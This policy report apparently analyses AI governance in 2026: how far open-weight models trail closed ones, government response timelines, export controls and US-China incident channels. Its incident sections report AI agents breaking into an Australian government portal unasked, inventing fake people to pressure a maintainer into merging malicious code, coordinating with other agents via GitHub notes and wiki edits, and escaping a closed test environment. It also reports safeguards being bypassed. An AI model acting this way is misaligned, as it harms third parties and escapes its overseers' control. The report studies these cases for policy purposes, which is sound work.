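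Rivals can reach the same abilities through their own research or through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A distilled model may be an imperfect copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, is much worse than leading American models at exploiting software flaws. But once a rival's model is good enough for an attacker, withdrawing the original no longer keeps the ability out of attackers' hands. A and B may also never have consulted the rival's government.

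### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers estimate how quickly capabilities spread by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights stay private. They find the closed model that had already reached the open model's score and count the time between the two.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on attacks against simulated computer networks. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which would typically need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. The main network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, and each model tried it ten times. UK AISI regards the network result as weaker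 evidence because it is based on only a few networks. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

Epoch AI combines the results of many cyber tests into a single score for each model. In October 2026 the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, from April. They conclude that open-weight models lag by six to seven months, but warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

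In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability to estimate that open-weight models lag closed models by three months. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. He then made the same calculation for 3 December.

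| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar score | Lag at the open model's launch | Lag at a later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months | not calculated |
| Simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | nearly 7 months | not calculated |
| Combined cyber score | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, March and April 2026 | about 4 to 5 months | 6 to 7 months in October |
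| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 64 days | 93 days on 3 December |

Part of the difference comes from the end date researchers choose. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 days to 93 though its score did not change. Epoch AI counted to October. If it had counted to August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, its result would have been close to the lower British figure.

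The measured gap also depends on what is tested. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, which is less than its figure for cyber. Models may also do better on public tests than on new questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that researchers often run Chinese models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

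Another cyber estimate uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that a study by Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on this measure. The results depend greatly on how many tokens the testers allow. In the same study, one closed model could manage tasks of about 3 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

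None of these figures measures exactly how long a particular closed model keeps its lead. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and considered it the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It scores 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index, and by that measure no open-weight model had caught up with it six months later. But Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had already concluded in September that models with similar abilities had arrived. An attacker can use a less capable model than Mythos Preview if it is good enough for the attack.

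All the comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so the lag between the leading companies' best models and open-weight models is probably longer than measured. Governments can use that extra time only if they know about the unreleased models.

### A time budget for governments

Suppose a closed model turns out to be dangerous, and governments want defences in place before an open-weight model with the same ability appears. Assume they need 30 days to test the closed model, 3 to notify one another, 60 to choose a response and 60 to carry it out. The notification period matches the 72-hour deadline that some have proposed for incident reports. Because nobody can recall open weights, the response would mostly be preparation, such as fixing software or making sure that suppliers of genetic material check their orders.

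| | Days without advance agreement | Days with advance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 30 | 30 |
| Notify | 3 | 3 |
| Decide | 60 | 10 |
| Act | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **153** | **103** |
| Time left if the lag is four months (122 days) | 31 days late | 19 days to spare |
| Time left if the lag is seven months (213 days) | 60 days to spare | 110 days to spare |

The difference between the low and high ends of the British estimate is therefore enough to change the outcome. An advance agreement mainly shortens the time needed to decide, because governments would already have settled what a given test result means and what each of them would do about it. Officials would only have to confirm that the result met the rule. The agreement could also prevent a long dispute over test methods, but it would not make the laboratory work much faster.

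A joint retest after every alarm would use up much of the time saved. A retest of 20 working days, or about four weeks, would raise the total from 103 days to 131, and governments would again be too late for a four-month lag. They could avoid this by starting the cheap, reversible preparations during the retest. Before governments agreed on anything more costly, for example, software companies could begin looking for the flaws the model had found.

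If the lag is 64 days, governments would act too late even if they decided instantly, because testing, notification and action take 93 days. Testing the model before release would help, but even with an advance agreement the remaining steps would take 73 days, nine days longer than the lag, so governments would still need to begin some preparations early. The 64-day figure comes from a general index and may not apply to dangerous abilities. The British cyber figures don't establish the lag for those abilities either, since UK AISI warns that they can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made.

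Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how the budget would have worked. Anthropic at first gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and by 17 September the American government's testing centre had assessed it as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. A 153-day response that started in April would have ended in September, after the announcement. The shorter response would have ended in July or August, at about the time of the announcement.

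Many countries may need more than thirty days for testing and sixty for action. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a study led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, looked at how well 24 countries had prepared and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for controlling how companies deploy AI. A country without a testing laboratory would have to rely on another country's result, and a warning would be of little use if no office had the staff to respond.

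### Who has power over a global release

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer of one of the most powerful models must appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

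These powers are strong against a company with many European customers, and they may affect its behaviour elsewhere if separate European and global versions are expensive to maintain. They are much weaker against a laboratory that publishes weights online and has no staff or income in Europe. The Act also generally doesn't apply to a model that a foreign company uses only for its own research.

No international body can recall a model. If country B refuses to act on A's warning about the biology model, the other countries that use it would each have to block it themselves. An advance agreement could partly make up for this if B promised to use its power over the company for everyone's benefit under stated conditions.

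On 16 October 2026, China published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export control list. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. It doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

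A model's core technology would be restricted if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable models, as Rong (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. California uses the same threshold for operations. Three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, exceed the parameter threshold. The exemption covers the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to install ERNIE 5.0 on a foreign customer's servers, although anybody abroad can download Kimi K3.

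The draft is strictest about a kind of deployment that the developer can still supervise, which is the opposite of what a foreign government worried about misuse would want. But protecting foreigners is not its main purpose. Analysts quoted in the state-affiliated Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) emphasise national security and keeping core technology in China. The commerce ministry also mentioned misuse, including AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself.

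The registration requirement may be more useful to other countries than the controls. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. If registration comes before publication, China could use it to require a test for dangerous capabilities while the weights are still private. A column in Singapore's Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, although it isn't doing so now.

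### The argument over open weights

Supporters of open weights point to people whom commercial services neglect or cannot reach. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers can diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its data and training code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open software.

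Access through a foreign company's interface does not fully replace open weights, because the company can raise its prices, change the model or withdraw it. Open weights also let users keep sensitive data on their own computers. Prices can differ widely too. UK AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

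Openness also helps safety research. Independent scientists can examine a model's internal workings, and rival governments can test the same files. Defenders can use the models too. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to fend off a cyberattack, according to The Decoder.

The main argument on the other side is that a mistake is permanent, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. The safeguards in recent models were also weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of these techniques worked against the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But the earlier GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous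 biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

In October, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding flaws is therefore not enough to prepare for a dangerous model, because a published fix can show attackers where to look before users have installed it.

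Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that restricting a closed model has little point when open ones are catching up. He is right that restrictions can't keep such abilities away from attackers forever. But a delay of a few months still helps if defenders use it, and the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in that time.

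Much of the dispute disappears if governments apply rules only to models that cross a dangerous-capability threshold. A cassava model on a phone would fall far below it. The difficult case is a large general-purpose model that would help both universities in poor countries and criminals. Governments could require developers to test such a model and give defenders access before publishing the weights. Z.ai initially limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If every developer gave defenders 60 days' access before publication, a four-month lag would become six months, and even the 153-day response would finish in time.

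### Releasing from the most permissive country

Such a delay would work only if developers couldn't avoid it by moving. Suppose countries A and B require the 60-day delay and country C doesn't. A company in C can publish first and win users, and people in A and B can download its model the same day. Companies in A and B would have a reason to move to C or to demand that their governments drop the rule. C would gain investment and jobs, and every country would share the risk.

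Moving is harder than this suggests, because AI companies depend on staff, investors, chips and customers in particular countries. The Chinese AI agent Manus shows how a home government can use such ties. Its developer moved its headquarters and main employees to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. China began an investigation within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the parties to cancel the deal. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again. According to Rong, the case helped lead to the October draft. China was protecting its technology, but a government could use similar powers to stop a company from moving abroad to avoid a safety test.

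Published weights are much easier to move abroad than a company. A developer can send the files to a foreign partner in hours, and a government that tries to reverse the transfer will probably fail. An agreement would therefore have to apply to the developer's decision to publish, wherever the files are hosted, and include every country with a laboratory near the frontier. Those are currently, above all, the United States and China.

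The American and Chinese governments are not moving towards a common rule on open models. Trivium China, a research firm, describes Beijing as moving to restrict the spread of Chinese open models abroad and Washington as moving to restrict their entry into the United States. According to Mozilla, the American government has since considered banning open weights and decided against it. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between the American and Chinese camps. If each camp wrote its own rules for publishing weights, people in both could download whatever the looser rules allowed.

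## What happened in the cross-border incidents of 2026

Rules about publishing model weights would have done little about most of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026. In four of the five cases below, a developer or a government laboratory was using the model internally, and other countries had no way to monitor it. The fifth, the Grok scandal, involved a product sold worldwide. Each account covers what happened, when somebody noticed, who learned of it and when, which governments acted, and what a rule agreed in advance would have changed.

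### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal with totals for health spending and drug subsidies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the break-in at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time. Many reports give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in America. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, which doesn't fit the documents.

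The agent retrieved public and non-public data and read parts of the portal's internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive" and was more worried that nobody had asked the agent to break in. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies largely on the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI's model reached four Australian government systems in all.

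Nobody in Australia noticed the activity, and neither did OpenAI at the time. The company found it while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after a separate incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face. The news then spread slowly through both organisations.

| Date (Canberra time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox where members of the public report security flaws |
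| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 22 September | The agency asks OpenAI for details, and officials get a technical briefing |
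| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

Albanese made the announcement in New York, where he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were attending the UN General Assembly. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable manner. Marles had met Altman earlier in September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the matter. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

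Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It also set up a taskforce and an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian security agencies had missed the break-in. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI would send its chief strategy officer to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

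No American law required OpenAI to tell anyone. Discussing a similar incident, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, said the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has since introduced its own voluntary framework for disclosing such cases.

An agreed reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. The public learned of the break-in 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and about 29 more to tell Australia, and the Australian government had the information for the last 14 days before it became public. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required a warning by 15 August, 26 days before the email. But the rule would have to cover unauthorised access by an AI agent even when nobody is hurt, which California's law does not.

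OpenAI chose poorly in writing to a public inbox, but it offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, and the agency took 12 days to ask for details. If Australia had had an office open around the clock for such warnings, as the nuclear convention requires for reactor accidents, the prime minister's staff could have known on 10 September, which might have saved another week. Such an office would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the problem, which only monitoring the agents as they worked would have done.

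### A British test that reached real people

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do at their best. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

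In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent malicious files and messages to people directly, and one left notes on the software platform GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. The institute found no harm, but noted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it. The institute could not be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

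Security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The institute told GitHub and contacted other affected parties, but does not say when. It published its account on 4 August, as Cyber Daily reports. The account names no foreign government among those the institute warned.

The British government was the only one known to have acted. It suspended its highest-risk cyber tests, and UK AISI resumed most of its testing in the week of 1 October, about nine weeks after the runs stopped. By then it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. On 28 September AISI also published the results of simulations based on the incident, in which a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted such attacks on software projects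 more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

A faster warning to other governments would have made no difference to the people the agents targeted, because the institute stopped the runs before it could have written one. The institute describes its settings as common practice in frontier testing, so any member of the Network might have been running a similar test that week. An alert on 28 July would have been more useful to these other laboratories, giving them seven more days to check.

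Earlier warnings did not prevent the British incident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute compared it to one OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July, four days before the British agents' activity began. The institute admits that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. The British report did not prevent similar incidents either. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three in October, when agents in another organisation's test of AI behaviour probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff.

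An agreement would therefore do more good if it also required recipients of an alert to check their own tests and reply within a few days. It would have to apply to whoever is running the model. Most reporting rules apply to developers, but the operator here was a government laboratory whose job is to find this kind of danger.

The nine-week suspension also left countries that depend on British results with less information when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 partway through it. Governments could agree in advance that when one institute has to stop testing, another will take over its urgent tests, provided it doesn't simply copy the settings that caused the problem.

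### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to stay inside a closed test environment contacted a public chatbot service. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the event less serious than its earlier ones but still paused the training and evaluation of its newest models, for the second time in three months. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running.

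The public found out on 25 September, and it is unclear whether any government knew sooner. Australian officials received their technical briefing on the Medicare break-in on 22 September, two days into a pause that OpenAI had not yet announced.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September, the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Training resumed on 1 October.

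No government ordered the pause or approved the restart. OpenAI chose to pause more than a week before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington on 29 September, and it decided for itself when its new safeguards were good enough.

A 72-hour deadline would have made little difference here, since it would have brought the news forward by only two days. An agreement on how a pause ends could have mattered more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Both claims are much easier to check than "We are confident", and an inspector could do it in an afternoon.

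An agreement could also call for other developers to check for the same weakness before the first developer restarts. This would be less demanding than the coordinated pausing Alaga and Schuett propose, in which competitors also stop similar work. Anthropic had already moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training, but it did so after incidents of its own.

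A strict rule could punish the company that behaved best. OpenAI detected this event in minutes and stopped work over something fairly minor. If every pause meant an immediate public announcement and questions from a dozen governments, a developer might decide that a small escape didn't justify pausing. A confidential notice, first to the home government and then through an incident channel, would preserve more of the incentive to pause.

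### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says the companies told the US government first. They do not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

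The date of the discoveries is unknown. The US government must have known about them by 2 December, when its National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards. American officials also briefed Britain. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, an article in The Record, reports that the British agency confirmed the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The agency, too, saw no immediate threat.

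Other countries can act on the public advice. The newer standards are available to everyone, so a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta can start replacing its old cryptography as soon as one in London can. It can list the systems that depend on older algorithms and keep its most sensitive secrets off them, on the assumption that somebody who records its encrypted messages today may be able to read them in a few years.

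It can't decide which systems to replace first, so a country that knows which algorithm is weak has an advantage. In an invented example, a government has 900 important systems, 300 on each of three algorithms, and can convert 50 a month. If it knows which algorithm is weak, it can protect every exposed system in six months. If it doesn't, it will probably have converted only about 100 of the 300 exposed systems by then, and it may need 18 months to convert them all.

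There are good reasons for the secrecy. Naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look, and each additional government that knows it could leak it. Some would be tempted to use the weakness themselves, but the governments that already know face the same temptation. The National Security Agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so a country that hasn't been told has reason to wonder whether the delay is entirely for its benefit.

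Secrecy may not last long in any case. Two companies separately found weaknesses, though not necessarily the same ones, and a third developer in another country could do so too. The two companies now plan to switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

Most of the proposed incident rules would not cover this case, because no model misbehaved and nobody was hurt. It is closer to country A's experiment with biology volunteers, because a laboratory discovered that a model could do something dangerous. A rule for such findings could give every government the protective advice on the same day, with a deadline for acting on it, and have a small group of cryptographers from several countries see the details and confirm them. Britain played roughly the role of that small group, but this depended on its close relationship with Washington. With an agreed rule, India or Brazil would know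 in advance whether its experts would be included.

### One chatbot, many governments

The Grok scandal involved sexualised images of real people, some of them children, that users had been making since December 2025. Officials could see the images for themselves, so they did not need an investigation to detect the problem. It is unknown when xAI first noticed it or whether the company formally warned any government.

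Governments reacted separately. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, and Britain opened an investigation. In mid-January 2026 the company announced that it would block such images where they were illegal. French authorities raided the offices of X on 3 February. Protection under the company's block depended on the law where the user lived, rather than the victim. Someone in a country without such a law could still make an image of a woman in Kuala Lumpur, and Malaysia's ban on the chatbot could not prevent this.

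Acting separately had the clear advantage of speed, because Malaysia and Indonesia did not have to wait for anyone's consent. A rule requiring every government to agree before acting would have been worse than no rule. At the peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour, each extra day of discussion would have meant about 160,000 more images.

An agreement could have kept that freedom and still improved the result. The Just Security proposal, in which national institutes exchange data within 24 to 48 hours, would have let governments compare what the company told each of them. Institutes in ten countries could have sent Grok the same harmless test requests every day and published where it still produced such images of fictional people. They could also have jointly demanded that xAI disable the function everywhere until it worked safely, instead of making separate demands that the company could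 meet country by country.

Governments would not have needed identical laws to make a joint demand. They differ on sexual images of adults, but hardly any would defend making such images of real children. A demand limited to images of children would have been narrower than what Britain or Malaysia wanted at home, but each could have gone further on its own territory.

### What the disclosed cases leave out

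Somebody noticed these five cases and made them public, so they are not a representative sample of what happened in 2026. Several other cases show how much detection and disclosure depended on chance.

In May a large group of OpenAI agents began using DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board, and made more than 15,000 edits. According to The Next Web, two people searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents found the edits in late August. Reuters published the story on 4 September. OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks without making it public. In late August the company knew of at least two incidents abroad that it had not disclosed, and outsiders found only one of them.

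Later in September, OpenAI reported that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with American government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had seen only public information there. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes further activity that the research laboratory Transluce then found. Agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website. Other activity involved the Justice and Commerce departments and websites in five states, and Transluce could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Even when somebody notices an incident, it may be impossible to tell whose model was responsible, and so which company or government should have reported it.

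Victims can't be relied on to notice either. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models had reached real systems. 北京商报 reports that two affected companies didn't know until Anthropic told them. Australia was similarly unaware for almost three months.

The results of these reviews differ too much to give a general rate. The British institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, while Anthropic found one incident in every 47,000 runs. The British agents had open internet access, hard tasks and no filters, whereas Anthropic's were mostly in environments that were supposed to be closed. Neither figure measures how often such incidents happen at a company that uses different settings or has never looked for them. The British institute has also searched about 40,000 of its older transcripts for similar behaviour.

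The direction of the bias is unclear as well. Serious incidents may be over-represented because they are harder to hide, or harmless ones may be because companies risk little by admitting to them. All the agents identified in these cases ran on American developers' models, but that is weak evidence that other developers' models behave better. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it went back through billions of runs, and a developer that never reviews its past runs will have nothing to disclose.

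Governments could estimate how many incidents have been missed if two groups searched separately and compared their lists. Suppose a developer's own review finds 20 incidents and outside researchers find 10, of which four are also on the developer's list. The developer has found 40% of the outsiders' incidents. If it has also found 40% of all incidents, there were about 50, and the two searches together missed 24. The true number would be higher if both groups had looked in the same obvious places. Nobody can make this calculation for 2026, because no developer has published a full list. Being able to make it would be reason enough to require developers to report one, even in confidence.

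### How long each step took

Operators took between 15 minutes and almost eight weeks to notice these incidents, and a reporting deadline can shorten only the steps after that. Typical delays are probably longer than the known ones, since the table leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

| Incident | Start | Operator noticed | First government learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
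| Australian health portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August (up to 54 days) | Email arrived 10 September (at least 29 days later) | 24 September (14 days later) |
| British cyber test | 25 July 2026 | 28 July (3 days) | Britain: 28 July, since the operator was a government institute. Others: unknown | 4 August (7 days later) |
| OpenAI's September pause | 20 September 2026 | 20 September (15 minutes) | Unknown | 25 September (5 days after detection) |
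| Cryptographic weaknesses | Unknown | Unknown | United States: unknown, but by 2 December. Britain: unknown | 5 December (at least 3 days after the US government) |
| Grok images | December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | December 2025, exact day unknown |

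## What governments have promised to tell each other

American officials could rely on a close alliance when they briefed Britain about the cryptographic weaknesses. The United States and China have no such alliance, but in September 2026 their presidents agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Most developers near the frontier are in these two countries, so a working channel could cover most of the models likely to cause a crisis. So far, each government has published one sentence describing the channel.

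### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Beijing as treating the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

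That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the final decision. Suppose an AI system reads radar data, reports an incoming attack and recommends a response, and a president with ten minutes to choose follows its advice. The government could still say it had kept its commitment, because a human made the decision.

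The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society mainly blames how the American side had staffed it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks while incidents with frontier systems multiplied. In May 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

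This time trade negotiators took charge. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai saw a practical advantage, because the trade teams already met regularly, but expected the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry described that month's AI talks as the first under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

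Relying on the trade teams also makes the AI talks dependent on trade relations. The current tariff truce lasts until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the officials responsible for AI warnings could stop speaking to each other.

A near miss may have added some urgency. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, Wang (2026) relays a CNN story that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces had begun preparing to board it when a senior analyst reread the report and had the operation called off. CNN published the story two days before the New York meeting, and Wang suggests that it led to the incident channel. Neither government has made that connection, and the dates are weak evidence for it, since the presidents had already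 agreed in May to talk.

### One agreement, two texts

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments each published their own version of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
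| Status | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions are close enough that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. The main difference is the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference does not matter as long as everyone treats the terms as synonyms. But most people outside the Trump administration use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, so a government that wanted to avoid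 reporting could argue that a break-in by an ordinary coding agent was not an "SI incident".

A separate Chinese account of the presidents' meeting said that "AI must be kept under human control" and called for joint efforts to stop people misusing the technology (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but vaguer. For example, a company might reasonably claim to have an agent under human control if it can switch the agent off at any time, even if it lets the agent work alone for a week.

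*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Officials might therefore have to report an AI incident through a civilian channel, a military one or both, and nobody has explained how they should choose.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

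In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave more detail and said the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple" from China, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", and he confirmed the plan for a direct channel for serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

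These were American expectations. China's public summary did not list pre-release testing or the other work areas Bessent named, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the two countries did exchange testing methods, that would partly make up for China's absence from the Network's joint exercises.

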